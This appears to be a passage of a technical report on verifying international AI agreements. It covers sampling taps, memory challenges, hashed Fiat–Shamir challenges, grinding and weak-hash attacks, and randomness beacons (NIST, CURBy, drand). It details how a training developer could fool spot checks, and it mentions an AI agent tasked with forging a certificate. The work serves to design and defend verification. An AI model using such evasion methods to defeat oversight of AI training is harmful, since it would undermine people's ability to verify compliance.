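Hashing all traffic is practical on the links that carry prompts and answers, because they carry fairly little. The links between chips inside a data center carry far more. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* calculates that a tap recording all the data between servers could fill a one-terabyte drive in about ten seconds. It therefore proposes taps that log only random samples of what enters and leaves the chips. A trusted set of chips would later compare the samples with the work the prover declared.

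In this arrangement, the tap has to sample the data as they go by, and a later challenge can't recover anything the tap did not log. The prover must therefore be unable to predict which moments the tap will record.

Cankaya suggests randomly sampling the optical signals on these internal links too, particularly to monitor training, where the chips constantly exchange updates. Engineers at Amodo Design are studying whether simple glass splitters work at the high speeds of these links. Whether taps can be installed there quickly and at a realistic cost depends on the result.

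A memory challenge tests what data a machine is holding at a given moment. The verifier requests the data at a random location and times the reply. Reading from ordinary working memory takes about 100 nanoseconds, while fetching the data from another server takes one to two microseconds and reading it from even a very fast solid-state drive takes about three. To check that no undeclared data remain, the verifier can fill the whole memory with random noise and then request random pieces of it. Filling the working memory of a group of servers would take tens of minutes, and filling their drives would take hours.

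The timing is informative only if the prover can't prepare the answer beforehand, so the probe needs fresh numbers that the prover can't predict. Cankaya lists generating these numbers among the unsolved problems. Cankaya also knows of no demonstration that a network probe can distinguish one server's memory from another's.

### Who makes the draw

These proposals give careful accounts of taps, splitters and hashes, but say little about the random choice itself.

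| Proposal | When the choice happens | Who chooses | Random number generator | Can the prover check that the choice was random? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenges to stored hashes (Cankaya) | After the traffic passes | The verifier | Not named | No method given |
| Challenges to stored hashes (Cankaya and colleagues) | After the traffic passes | The verifier | Not named for the audit | Audit protocol left out of scope |
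| Taps that log samples (*Verifying International Agreements on AI*) | While the data pass | The tap | Not named in the tap protocol | It can inspect the device, but the protocol includes no test of the draw |
| Sampling on internal links (Cankaya) | While the data pass | Not stated | Not named | Not stated |
| Memory challenges (Cankaya) | At the moment of the challenge | The verifier | Must be unpredictable, but not named | Not stated |

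The gap is easiest to fill for stored hashes. After the hashes arrive, the verifier could draw the sample alone, using its own random number generator on its own territory. It would not have to trust any device in the prover's building to keep the choice secret, and the prover would have no chance to stall the draw. The verifier would receive only a short verdict, which limits what it could learn by aiming the draw at secrets, the usual objection to a private draw. Thousands of well-aimed questions a day could still add up, so both sides should approve the programs that produce the verdicts. A biased choice also can't turn honest work into a violation. But other treaty members could not tell whether a clean result came from a real random sample, and they might prefer a public beacon.

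Live sampling is harder because the random numbers have to be used inside the prover's building, often before anyone has committed to anything. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* relies on both sides vetting the same simple, open design and on taking some of the devices apart. Cankaya doubts that rivals can come to trust any but the simplest chips this way, citing three decades of failed attempts to do so in nuclear arms control. If Cankaya is right, a tap that chooses its own samples is a weak point, because a doctored random number generator is especially hard to spot.

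The joint coin flips in the fingerprinting design would not solve this without changes. They supply random values for certain packet header fields, and the two sides' devices prepare these values in bulk before the packets arrive. This works for headers, but if the same values determined which packets to record, the prover would know the sample in advance. For live sampling, the verifier might do better to give the prover the hash of a secret seed, have the tap use the seed to select packets, and reveal the seed afterward. The prover could then check that the tap had selected the right packets, though the seed would still have to stay secret inside the tap until the verifier revealed it.

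Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, are more explicit about the order of events. The prover commits to its data, starting weights and model design before training. At every training step, it publishes Merkle roots of intermediate results from each layer, while taps or secured network cards hash the traffic between servers. The auditor signs the end of this chain of commitments, which freezes it, and the "audit seed" is opened only after that. For a chosen step, the prover repeats the computation and proves that the results match its commitments. The proof covers a random sample of the calculations within the step.

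Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the extra work during training, mostly making the run exactly repeatable, would add about 2–10% to the cost of training a model with 405 billion parameters, not counting the cost of producing the proofs. They have not yet measured the performance of the full system, and they expect a deployable proof of concept in about three years. Storage limits how long the draw can wait. Saving the weights after each of 100 steps takes 81 terabytes, so they propose that the prover keep only a moving window of recent steps. Unless the prover stores the whole run or can replay it exactly from older checkpoints, the auditor has to freeze the chain, open the seed and send the challenge before the chosen step drops out of the window.

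## Challenges derived by hashing the prover's own log

The design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues needs an auditor to send a challenge before old training steps drop out of storage. If the prover instead computed the challenge by hashing its committed log, it could open the chosen segments immediately, without an auditor online to request them. In a small spot check, however, this also lets the prover try different logs in private until the challenge misses every false segment.

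### Replacing the verifier with a hash

Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir introduced the method in *How to Prove Yourself* (1986). They started from an identification protocol in which the prover sends a commitment, the verifier replies with a random challenge, and the prover gives an answer that only the holder of a secret could work out. A digital signature has to convince people who were not part of that exchange, so Fiat and Shamir replaced the verifier's challenge with a hash of the commitment and the message. Cryptographers call this the Fiat–Shamir transformation and now use it to turn many kinds of interactive proof into a file that anyone can check later.

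For a training log, it would work like this:

1. The prover computes the Merkle root of the log.
2. It hashes the root to get a seed, and a published rule turns the seed into 60 segment numbers.
3. It publishes the root and opens those 60 segments.
4. Anyone can hash the root again, confirm the segment numbers and test the segments.

Another member of a treaty could still recheck the selection years later.

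Security proofs for the transformation usually treat the hash function as a "random oracle", an imaginary box that answers each new question at random and gives the same answer whenever the question is repeated. The only way to learn anything about an answer is to ask for it. A cheater can therefore only ask many questions, and the proof only has to show that no feasible number of them is likely to help. Real hash functions are short public programs that involve no randomness. The cryptographer Matthew Green warns in *How to prove false statements part 2* (2025) that idealised models like this one can create confidence in schemes that are completely insecure in practice.

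*Fiat-Shamir Transformation* (Orrù, 2026), a draft specification for the Internet Research Task Force, states that if an interactive proof is sound, the hashed version is sound too. This is a fair summary for proofs in which a cheater has a negligible chance of passing any one challenge, but it does not apply to a spot check that a cheater passes 4.6% of the time.

### Grinding

In a live check of the log with 50 false segments out of 1,000, the prover faces one draw of 60 segments. With a hashed challenge, the prover sees the draw before it shows anyone the root. If the draw includes a false segment, the prover can change the random string added to one entry to get a new root and a new draw.

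The prover needs about 22 attempts on average (1/0.046) and has a 95% chance of succeeding within 64. Each attempt takes about a dozen hashes, so a laptop can finish the search in well under a second. The verifier sees only the attempt that worked and cannot distinguish it from an honest log.

For live identification, Fiat and Shamir accepted a one-in-a-million chance of cheating, or about 20 bits of security, but for signatures they asked for at least 72 bits because a forger can test challenges offline. Modern cryptographic proofs use a larger margin. A false statement may still pass for a few weak challenges, as Green explains in *How to prove false statements? (Part 3)*, but these are so rare that searching for one is hopeless.

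A spot check can reach the same level only by opening many more segments. For the log with 5% of its segments false, the numbers are:

| Escape probability per attempt | Average attempts a cheater needs | Draws with replacement | Different segments to open, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6% | 22 | 60 | 59 |
| 2^−40 | 1.1 trillion | 541 | 416 |
| 2^−80 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 1,082 | 654 |
| 2^−128 | 3.4 × 10^38 | 1,730 | 810 |

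At 2^−80, sampling with replacement takes more draws than the log has segments. Even if the verifier never opens the same segment twice, it has to re-run about two-thirds of the training, which removes most of the reason for sampling.

Even 2^−80 may be too weak against a state. The Bitcoin network computes roughly 10^21 hashes a second. A government with comparable hardware built for grinding could make 2^80 attempts in about four hours, at a dozen hashes each.

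### What can be done about grinding

Extra draws are practical when the record has a huge number of pieces and each piece takes little computation to check. In Filecoin, for example, a network that pays people to store files, a storage provider has to prove that it holds a specially encoded copy of the data, and the network checks random pieces of that copy. For the interactive version, in which the challenge arrives after the provider's commitment, *Synthetic PoRep Security Analysis* gives a cheater's probability of passing 176 challenges as at most 0.961^176, just under 2^−10.

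A one-in-a-thousand chance of cheating successfully is tolerable if the provider gets one attempt, but not if it can grind, retrying until it gets challenges it can answer. *NI PoRep spec*, which describes a version with hashed challenges, therefore multiplies the minimum number of challenges by 12.8, to 2,253. This reduces a cheater's chance per attempt to about 2^−128. The sample is still tiny, since a 32 GiB file contains about a billion 32-byte pieces.

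A training log could work the same way if it had enough segments. In a run of a million updates with a checkpoint after each one, 1,082 draws would cover only about 0.1% of the work. But *OVIG*'s figures showed that verification with a checkpoint after every update takes far more resources than the training itself. The number of draws also rises quickly as the false share falls. If 0.1% of the updates are false, reaching 2^−80 takes about 55,000 draws.

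Cryptographic proofs avoid large samples by encoding the record so that a small change to it alters most of the encoded values. Suppose a record consists of 1,000 numbers. Exactly one polynomial of degree below 1,000 passes through all of them, and the prover can evaluate it at 4,000 points. Two different such polynomials agree at no more than 999 points, so changing one number in the record changes at least 3,001 of the 4,000 values. A random draw misses the change less than a quarter of the time, and 40 draws all miss it with probability below 2^−80.

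This protects a record against later changes but does not detect a record that was false from the start. Detecting false training requires the encoding to include the rules of the computation, so that a single wrong step breaks an equation at nearly every point. This amounts to a full cryptographic proof of training. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) cites a proof system that takes just under a second per update for a model with 10 million parameters, and describes such methods as too slow to be practical at scale.

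A deliberately slow hash function makes each attempt take longer. If one attempt takes an hour, a prover with 10,000 processors can still make 240,000 attempts in a day. The verifier would then need 302 draws instead of 60 to bring the escape probability back to 4.6%. Slow hashing is therefore useful mainly when a short deadline and an inventory of the prover's hardware limit how many attempts the prover can make.

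Adding a random value published after the commitment, as *OVIG* does, removes the benefit of grinding but means relying on whoever publishes the value.

*Synthetic PoRep Security Analysis* examines a scheme in which a hash generates a large set of candidate challenges, and later randomness selects a few of them. The provider can discard whatever it doesn't need for the candidates, so it stores less while it waits for that randomness. It can grind only for a candidate set with more challenges that it can answer.

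This works poorly for a short training log. If the hash picked 200 candidates from the 1,000 segments, a cheater would need about 96,000 attempts on average to find a set with no false segments, and the later draw could not then select one. Raising the number of attempts to 2^80 would require a set of at least 654 segments, so the prover would save only about a third of the storage.

### Values left out of the hash

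Everything the prover can still change has to go into the hash. If a value is left out, the prover can compute the challenge first and choose that value afterward. Cryptographers call this mistake weak Fiat–Shamir.

*Attacks on Fiat-Shamir*, a post on a research forum, shows it with a proof that someone knows a secret exponent. The public values are *g* and γ, and the prover claims to know the number *w* for which γ = *g*^*w*. It commits to a value α, receives a challenge *c*, and answers with a number *z*. The verifier accepts if

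*g*^*z* = α · γ^*c*

In the weak version, *c* is the hash of α alone. A cheater picks α, computes *c*, picks any *z*, and only then sets γ to *g*^(*z*/*c*) · α^(−1/*c*). The equation holds, although the cheater may not know *w*. Hashing *g*, γ and α together prevents this, because any change to γ gives a different challenge.

In *How Not to Prove Yourself*, Bernhard, Pereira and Warinschi (2012) found the weak version, which hashes the commitment but not the statement, in the online voting system Helios. Helios used such proofs to force voters and officials to follow the rules. Under plausible circumstances, dishonest participants could make the count run forever or alter the result.

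In *Weak Fiat-Shamir Attacks on Modern Proof Systems*, Dao and colleagues (2023) surveyed open-source software and found that the mistake persisted in 36 implementations, affecting 12 proof systems. One of these flaws could have let an attacker create unlimited currency on a private smart-contract platform. Filecoin's *SnarkPack v2* describes errors in how software that combines many storage proofs into one used the Fiat-Shamir transformation. Filecoin's cryptographers found no direct attack but fixed the errors anyway.

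Two researchers at the security firm OtterSec later found the flaw in six more systems: Jolt, Nexus, Cairo-M, Ceno, Expander and Binius64. Most of these are zkVMs, which produce a proof that a program ran correctly on given inputs. Sheoran and Wik, in *Unfaithful claims*, explain that each system left out some value *V* that affected the verifier's final equation. In the simplest cases, that equation had the form

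*aV* + *b* = target

where the challenges determine *a* and *b*. A cheater could compute both and solve for *V*. Sheoran and Wik could use this to "prove" impossible results, such as a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem. They reported the flaws between September and December 2025, and the last fix came in March 2026. Each fix took only a line or two of code.

Sheoran and Wik give several reasons why the mistake recurs. Academic papers usually describe the interactive protocol and leave programmers to decide what to hash. In a system with many modules, the programmers of each may assume that another module does the hashing. Hashing takes time, so programmers are under pressure to leave things out. Ordinary tests run an honest prover, which never exploits the gap. One safeguard is software that automatically hashes every message from the prover, but Binius64 was designed along these lines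 and still left out the public inputs. Orrù's draft, revised in August 2026, specifies how to encode the prover's messages for hashing, which should leave programmers less to decide.

The same error can occur in many ways with a training log. Suppose the seed comes from a hash of the checkpoints but not of the declared training data. The prover could see which segments the verifier will open, then look for a data declaration that fits them. The hash should also cover the data, the settings, the number of segments and the tolerance, unless the agreement has already fixed them.

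### A limit that no hash function removes

Even when the hash covers everything, the random-oracle assumption can fail. Goldwasser and Kalai (2003), in *On the (In)security of the Fiat–Shamir Paradigm*, showed that some interactive protocols are secure with a live verifier but insecure whichever hash function replaces the verifier. Roughly, such a protocol accepts any prover who can present, in advance, a short program that outputs the challenge. Nobody can do this when a live verifier picks the challenge at random, but when a hash function supplies the challenge, the prover can present the function's own code.

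For two decades, the known examples were artificial protocols that researchers had designed to fail. Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov (2025), in *How to Prove False Statements*, attacked a standard proof system based on the GKR protocol, which checks a computation layer by layer and has practical uses. In their attack, the prover writes a program that computes the Fiat–Shamir hash as it runs. The prover can design the program around the challenge that the hash will produce, so that a false claim about the output passes the verifier's test. For any program and any desired output, they could construct a second program that behaves identically and comes with an accepted proof of that output, even if the output is wrong.

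The attack works with any hash function and, as *Attacks on Fiat-Shamir* notes, against the strong form of the transformation. But the attacker has to control the program that the proof is about. The result does not break SHA-256 or show that ordinary digital signatures are unsafe.

The attack also matters little for a hash that only picks segment numbers, since 22 attempts at grinding defeat the small spot check without it. It matters more for cryptographic proofs of training, because an AI developer normally writes its own training program. An agreement that relied on such proofs would need to restrict who can write the program or use a proof system that the attack doesn't work on.

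Experts disagreed about how serious the attack was. In *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, the security writer Bruce Schneier called the result exciting in theory, but expected no practical attacks and considered the vulnerable situations "highly contrived". The cryptographer Eylon Yogev said in *Quanta Magazine*, in a passage that Hasnain (2025) reposted, "I believe it could be easily used to actually steal money." In the same passage, Ran Canetti suggested that cryptographers might have to revise other results they think they have proved.

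Later work makes the problem look less contrived than Schneier suggested. *How to prove more false statements* (Fenzi, 2026) extends the attack to proof systems that run a program to generate the mathematical statement they will prove, which is a common arrangement. Variants of two well-known systems, Spartan and Aurora, are vulnerable when the attacker controls the program and the conversion from program to statement is flexible enough. As a remedy, Fenzi proposes deriving the first challenge from the generated statement instead of from the program, so that the prover has to fix exactly what it is claiming before the challenge exists, as in a spot check. Fenzi proves that the hashed system is then as sound as the same protocol for statements that no program generates.

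### A hashed challenge at every training step

*Training Witnesses* applies hashed challenges to the training of language models. Liu and Sharma want machine learning researchers to be able to show which data they used, without asking anyone else to repeat the training. A recording program runs next to the training on the trainer's own machines and adds an entry to a chain of hashes for every update:

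1. The program records short fingerprints of the weights, the optimizer's running averages and the batch of data.
2. The trainer performs the update, and the program records fingerprints of the results.
3. The program hashes these fingerprints with the previous entry and a nonce, a number for use in one session only. It turns the hash into a number between 0 and 1.
4. If the number is 0.01 or less, the program repeats the update from the saved inputs and compares the results.

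The order within each update is right, because the trainer reports its result before the program decides whether to check it. Overhead is also low, since with 1% of updates checked, training a 2.02-billion-parameter model took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. In tests with corrupted training data, the detection rate closely matched the predictions.

The recording program generates the nonce and writes it into the opening entry, along with hashes of the starting weights and the declared update rule, so the nonce is fixed before the first update. The nonce is not secret, because a verifier needs it to check the certificate. Secret key material inside the program keeps the trainer from predicting the draws. This material goes into every hash and changes after each use.

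Without that secret, the hashed challenge would give almost no protection. A trainer that could compute the hash would test each false update before submitting it, and 99% of the time the update would escape. If the update would be caught, the trainer would alter it slightly and try again. Getting a thousand false updates through this way would take about 1,010 attempts. If the draws were unpredictable, it would take about 23,000 complete runs on average, because a single failure would spoil a run. Fenzi notes that even with an ideal hash function, the transformation is secure only for protocols with "state-restoration soundness", which means that a cheater gains nothing useful by going back to an earlier point and getting a new challenge.

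The secret is in an obfuscated program on hardware that the trainer controls. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer cannot extract, modify or imitate the program's code. They asked an AI agent running Kimi K3 to reverse-engineer the program and forge a certificate, and the agent had not succeeded after eight hours. The program had no professional security audit, and they do not claim that the obfuscation is fully secure. This is weak evidence that the program would withstand attack under a treaty whose members would include governments with some of the world's best hackers.

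A trainer might not have to extract the key. It could save a copy of the machine's memory just before a false update, let the program make its draw, and restore the copy if the draw was unfavorable. This would also restore the old key, and the trainer could then try a slightly different update. Liu and Sharma assume the trainer controls memory and storage, and they describe no defense against this attack. Normally the program sends its entries to the verifier's website as training proceeds, so the trainer would have to hold an entry back until it knew the draw. That may be possible, because the website can save its progress when a trainer disconnects. The certificate can also go to a local disk, which would let the trainer retry at its own pace.

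For stronger guarantees, Liu and Sharma suggest running the recording steps in a zkVM instead of in the obfuscated program. This could prove that the program computed its hashes correctly. But whoever runs a zkVM can see its inputs, so if the trainer ran it, the trainer could see the key.

The trainer could also abandon a session and start another. Liu and Sharma assume that the verifier registers one attempt per nonce and rejects abandoned runs, but they set no limit on the number of nonces. They argue that retrying is impractical anyway, since a check probability of 1% means that a cheater needs 100 full training runs on average to get a valid one. This seems to be a mistake. One hundred is the average number of updates per check. If *k* updates are false and every check of a false update exposes it, the average number of runs needed is

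1 / 0.99^*k*

This comes to 1.01 runs for one false update, 2.7 for a hundred, and about 100 only when *k* reaches 458. A trainer could also put its false updates first and stop as soon as the program caught one. A failed attempt would then take fewer than a hundred updates on average instead of a full run.

The formal proof is weaker than the experiments as well. Its bound on escape is ε^*k*, where

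ε = max(1 − *pg*/*N*, 1 − *p*)

Here *p* is the probability of a check, *N* is the number of parameters, and *g* is the smallest number of parameters that a change can affect without altering the fingerprint of the weights. With *p* at 1%, *N* at 100 million and *g* at 100, the proof would allow a cheater with a thousand false updates to escape 99.999% of the time. Actual cheating probably changes far more than 100 parameters, and the experiments detected attempts to evade the fingerprint, but a treaty could not rely on the proof alone.

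The verifier could fix most of the retry problem by making the draws itself. The program already sends its entries over a live connection, so the verifier's server could wait for each entry and reply with a fresh random decision. If a trainer restored an old copy of its machine, the server would already hold the entry. The verifier would also need to issue the session numbers, count abandoned sessions and treat a missing reply as a failure. The trainer would have to keep the inputs to each update until the server replied, and the verifier would still have to trust the repeated calculation on the trainer's machine.

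## The NIST randomness beacon

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency that sets technical standards, runs a randomness beacon that can supply later random values for a challenge. NIST opened a prototype in September 2013 and started the current version in July 2018. Every minute, the beacon publishes a pulse with 512 fresh random bits, which anyone can download. The cryptographer Ron Rivest helped start the project by telling NIST that public randomness could be valuable for auditing voting machines. The project's web page, *Interoperable Randomness Beacons*, lists two aims that suit any spot check: to keep auditors from biasing a selection, and to keep the people they audit from knowing it in advance.

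*A Reference for Randomness Beacons* (Kelsey, Brandão and colleagues, 2019) describes the format in enough detail for other countries to run compatible beacons, and projects in Chile and Brazil planned to do so. The document is still a draft. NIST intended to publish a final version in 2022 but was still working on it in January 2025. NIST also still calls the running service a prototype.

### What a pulse contains

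The beacon builds each pulse as follows:

1. At least two independent generators each produce 512 random bits. The beacon's software hashes them together to get a local random value, which it keeps secret until the next pulse.
2. The software puts the hash of that secret value into the current pulse as a commitment. It also reveals the local value that the previous pulse committed to.
3. It adds a serial number, a timestamp and the output of the previous pulse.
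4. A separate hardware module signs all of this.
5. The software hashes the whole pulse, including the signature. The result is the output value, the 512 bits that users of a single beacon should take.

Because each output goes into the next pulse, altering an old pulse would change every later one. Each pulse also repeats the output of the first pulse of the hour, day, month and year. These extra links let a user check the connection between two pulses 50 years apart using fewer than 200 pulses instead of about 26 million.

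### Drawing segments from the 1,000-segment log

For a sample that strangers can check later, Kelsey and colleagues advise fixing everything about the draw before the pulse appears. For the training log, the two sides would write a statement containing:

- the Merkle root of the log and the numbering of its segments
- the hash of the program that turns a seed into 60 segment numbers
- the exact pulse, for example NIST's pulse for noon UTC on a given date
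- what happens if that pulse never appears.

They hash the program and the statement together to get a short value *H*, and publish *H*. When the pulse comes out, anyone can compute

seed = hash(*H*, output value of the pulse)

The program hashes the seed, then hashes the result with a counter that runs from 1 to 60. It treats each of the 60 hashes as a large number, divides it by 1,000, and uses the remainder to pick a segment. Some remainders are slightly more likely than others, but the bias is below 2^−128. If the program can pick the same segment more than once, the chance of missing all 50 false segments is the same 4.6% as before.

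Naming the exact pulse matters because there are 1,440 a day, and about 66 of them would produce a draw that misses every false segment. A user who chose the pulse afterward could pick one of those. If the parties don't publish their statement or its hash at least a day ahead, Kelsey and colleagues recommend a default pulse, at noon UTC and preferably on the first of the month, so that nobody can choose a favorable one.

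States that use the beacon also need to agree in advance on a rule for missing pulses. A US government shutdown stopped the beacon from 26 December 2018 to 28 January 2019, a gap of about 47,000 pulses. Two states with a draw due in that period and no such rule would have had to negotiate a replacement draw after the prover had fixed its log. The obvious rule, using the next pulse that appears, gives a redraw to anyone who can see a pulse early and stop the beacon from releasing it.

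The beacon keeps no record of its users' statements. A document that quotes a pulse can't be older than the pulse, but the pulse doesn't show that *H* existed before it. The prover would therefore have to send *H* to the verifier, and perhaps to other treaty members, and collect signed receipts.

### What outsiders can check

Anyone can check a pulse's signature, its place in the chain, and whether its local value matches the earlier commitment. If the operator signs two different pulses for the same minute, anyone who holds both can prove that the operator broke the protocol.

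Kelsey and colleagues also list five "promises", which outsiders generally can't verify:

- The beacon never releases a pulse before its timestamp.
- Each local value comes from at least two independent generators of full quality.
- The beacon collects the random bits for a local value no more than a minute before the pulse that commits to it.
- If a pulse is more than 15 seconds late, the beacon skips it.
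- The serial numbers rise by one, and no two pulses have timestamps less than a minute apart.

A spot check depends mostly on the promises about early release, the generators and early collection. A pulse looks the same whether the operator computed it last week or this minute.

### Predicting, biasing and rewriting pulses

An intruder who controls the beacon's software can ignore the random number generators and use an encrypted counter as the local value. The numbers still look random, but an accomplice with the key can compute every future local value. The output also depends on a signature that the accomplice can't forge, but the intruder can use the software to get signatures from the signing module ahead of time and send the accomplice the finished pulses.

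Kelsey and colleagues also describe an attack that works without tampering with the beacon's software. A compromised clock runs fast, so the beacon produces a day's pulses in an hour and sends them to its database. The database, also compromised, leaks the pulses to the attacker but publishes them on schedule. The clock then slows down until it shows the correct time, and neither operators nor users notice the attack. Even without an attack, some advance knowledge is unavoidable because the software must hold each local value for about a minute before releasing it.

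An intruder in the software can bias a pulse by trying many local values and getting a signature for each, until the output suits them. In an example from Kelsey and colleagues, a module that makes about a million signatures a minute would let the intruder control about 20 bits of the output. Defeating a spot check takes much less control than that. An intruder working with the prover needs about 22 attempts to find an output that misses all 50 false segments, which takes roughly a thousandth of a second at that rate. The operator could limit how often the module signs, or prevent the part of the software that requests signatures from reading the results.

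To alter past pulses, an attacker would have to steal the signing key and control the database. An attacker who had the operators' cards and passphrases might need less than a minute of physical access to the signing module to copy the key. They could then replace every pulse from some date onward with a consistent false chain. Anyone who had saved an original pulse could detect that it had been replaced, so both sides of an inspection should save the pulse they use as soon as it appears.

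### External values

A pulse can also include the hash of a value from outside the beacon, such as lottery results, a closing stock index or the output of another beacon. The operator describes the source and the schedule beforehand. If a pulse includes the hash of Monday's lottery result, nobody could have computed that pulse, or any later one in the chain, before Monday's lottery.

This limits how far ahead a dishonest operator can work. If the external value changes once a day, the operator can compute about a day's pulses in advance, so a prover who commits an hour before the draw could already have learned the outcome from the operator. The prover's deadline should fall before the lottery, and the draw should use a pulse that includes the lottery result. The operator then can't tell the prover in time which segments are safe to falsify, but it can still bias the draw by trying different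 local values after the lottery.

In this arrangement, only the lottery protects against prediction. Two states that trusted the lottery could hash its result directly with *H* and skip the beacon. Doing so would also prevent the operator from biasing the draw.

### When the operator's government is a party

If the United States and China agreed to inspect each other's training logs and to draw the segments with NIST's beacon, the US government would run the draw when China inspected an American company. Someone at NIST could pass the pulse to the company a few seconds before the commitment deadline, and the company could then try different versions of its log until the sample missed the false segments. If the pulse came a day after the commitment, the conspirators would need to know it a day ahead. An external value that appeared during that day would rule this out, as long as neither side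 controlled its source.

When the United States inspects a Chinese company, a dishonest beacon operator could use the draw for espionage. If it computed a million signatures a minute, it could expect to find one within a minute that put any four segments of its choice into a sample of 60.

China couldn't verify that NIST had done neither of these things, and NIST couldn't prove it even if it were honest. NIST's part in standardizing Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that many cryptographers suspect of containing a back door, would add to China's suspicion. The beacon seems well suited to an American election audit in which the federal government has no stake, but a rival state would be unwise to rely on it alone.

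### Combining two beacons

Bennett and Smolin made an early case for combining beacons run by different organizations in different places. Their simplest method adds the beacons' bits together. Like a joint coin flip between prover and verifier, this is vulnerable to cheating, because a dishonest operator who sees the other bits first can choose the total. To prevent this, Bennett and Smolin proposed synchronizing the beacons so closely, relative to the distance between them, that even a signal at the speed of light would arrive too late to be used.

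They also considered hashing the outputs together instead of adding them. A beacon that receives the others' outputs first could still force several dozen bits of the result by trial and error, far more than it takes to defeat a small spot check.

The commitments in NIST's format achieve the same independence without such precise timing. If China ran a compatible beacon, the two states could draw a sample like this:

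1. They agree on a minute *T* and publish *H* in advance.
2. At *T*, each beacon publishes a pulse that contains the hash of its next local value. If either pulse is missing or invalid 45 seconds later, the attempt ends.
3. One minute after *T*, each beacon publishes its next pulse, which reveals the local value. Both sides check the values against the hashes.
4. They hash together the two outputs from *T*, the two local values and *H*. The result is the seed.

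As in a joint coin flip, only one beacon needs to be honest. If only the American beacon is honest, the Chinese one has already committed to its local value by the time the American one reveals its own. The 45-second cutoff ensures that both beacons have committed before an honest one reveals anything.

A beacon can still withhold its second pulse. Once the American beacon has revealed its value, the Chinese operator can compute the sample and then decide whether to publish. Kelsey and colleagues tell users to abandon the attempt if a pulse is missing, but leave it to them to decide what to do next. Trying again would give a prover that runs its own beacon a second draw, which would nearly double its chance of escaping detection. Using the American values alone would have the same problem, because the Chinese operator could also compute that sample before deciding whether to publish.

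Counting a missing pulse as a failed inspection would stop this, but it would also penalize an honest prover for outages like the one during the shutdown. Drawing a larger sample the second time would probably work better. If the prover's beacon fails and the verifier then opens 200 segments instead of 60, the second draw adds less than 0.01 percentage points to the chance of escape. An honest prover loses little, although the verifier has more segments to re-run. The sample should not grow when the verifier's own beacon fails, or the verifier could withhold a pulse to see more of the log.

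The two states could add a beacon in a third country. *A Yarn of Randomness* (Palfree, 2024) lists one in Chile and one under development in Singapore. Each extra beacon makes it more likely that at least one is run honestly, but it also adds an operator that can stall the draw.

When beacons can't be kept from reacting to each other, Bennett and Smolin suggest taking digits from each in turn. In a spot check with two beacons, each would pick 30 of the 60 segments. If the prover controlled one beacon, only the other beacon's 30 draws could catch it, and its chance of escape would be about 21%. Each beacon would have to pick 60 segments to bring that back to 4.6%. A verifier that controlled a beacon could also choose the segments that beacon picked.

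### CURBy and the Bell test

In June 2025, NIST announced the Colorado University Randomness Beacon (CURBy), which it built with the University of Colorado Boulder. Its random bits come from a Bell test, an experiment on pairs of entangled photons. Optical fibers carry the two photons of each pair to stations about 110 meters apart. Each station randomly picks one of two ways to measure its photon and records the result before a signal traveling at the speed of light could reach it with information about the other station's choice.

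If the photons' measurement results had been fixed from the start, the results at the two stations could agree only up to a certain limit. The measured agreement exceeds that limit, so the results cannot all have been settled in advance. One minute of trials, about 15 million, contains enough unpredictability for the university's software to extract 512 nearly uniform bits.

Kavuri, Palfree and colleagues (2024), in *Traceable random numbers from a nonlocal quantum advantage*, list what the certificate assumes:

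- No signal travels faster than light.
- The choice of measurements is independent of the devices.
- The operators have measured the times and distances correctly.
- The recording equipment is faithful and secure.

The certificate does not depend on how the photon source or the detectors work internally. This largely answers Bennett and Smolin's worry about a supplier that hides a predictable generator in the hardware.

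Only the people who run the recording equipment can be sure of it. NIST describes Bell tests as giving "internal assurance" to the operators of the experiment. Outsiders can recompute the statistics from the published data, but a dishonest operator could have invented data that pass the test. NIST notes that a quantum computer could, in principle, produce randomness that observers with no control over the experiment can certify. That is closer to what a rival state would need.

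In its first 40 days, in late 2023, CURBy produced a value in 7,434 of 7,454 attempts (99.7%), and 95% of the values in normal operation took between 207 and 328 seconds. The experiment runs for only about 17 hours a day because the refrigerators that cool its detectors need daily recycling. A request made during recycling takes about seven hours, and a fault once stretched the recycling to about 40 hours. Such delays are harmless for a hashed log, provided the prover keeps it, but they could give the prover time to alter a site before the value arrives.

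A Bell test shows that nobody could have known the results before the measurement, but not whether anyone has read them since. An operator could store genuine quantum bits for a week, leak them to a prover and then publish them as new. To prevent this, CURBy also uses an outside source of randomness. NIST passes the raw data privately to the university and publishes a hash of the data. The university then commits to using the next pulse of drand, a beacon that many organizations run jointly, as the seed for extracting the final bits.

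If the data are genuine, neither NIST nor the university can compute the final value until drand publishes its pulse. After that, the university's computers know the value before the public does. An agreement that used CURBy should therefore require the prover to commit before the drand pulse, not just before CURBy publishes its result. The university could also claim a failure after computing a value it disliked. Most of the 20 failures in the first 40 days were software errors that occurred while NIST was still collecting data, so a failure after the drand pulse should raise suspicion.

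## drand, a beacon run jointly by many organisations

The League of Entropy, a group of companies, universities and foundations, runs the drand beacon, which supplies the last ingredient of CURBy's values. More than half of the group's computers must cooperate to produce each drand value. Cloudflare's *League of Entropy* names five founders: the internet company Cloudflare, the Swiss university EPFL, Kudelski Security, Protocol Labs and the University of Chile. They started in 2019, and Protocol Labs' *Announcing the League of Entropy Mainnet Upgrade* dates the production service to July 2020. People who use drand for a spot check must trust that not too many members will conspire, but they don't have to trust a single agency such as NIST.

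### Splitting a key among operators

A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a private key can compute from a message, and that anyone can check with the matching public key. In a threshold signature scheme, *n* operators each hold a share of one private key. Any *t* of them can sign together, but fewer than *t* can neither sign nor predict the signature. On drand's newer network, quicknet, the operators sign the number of the current round, and the random value is a hash of the signature.

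The method relies on the fact that three points determine a quadratic curve but two do not. Take *t* = 3 and *n* = 5, and do all arithmetic modulo 101, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 101. Let the private key be 42 and the curve be

*q*(*x*) = 42 + 17*x* + 5*x*²

Operator 1 receives *q*(1), operator 2 receives *q*(2), and so on, which gives the shares 64, 96, 37, 89 and 50. Operators 1, 2 and 3 can recover the key by combining their shares with fixed weights:

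3 × 64 − 3 × 96 + 37 = −59, which is 42 modulo 101

Operators 3, 4 and 5 need different weights but get the same key:

10 × 37 − 15 × 89 + 6 × 50 = −665, which is also 42

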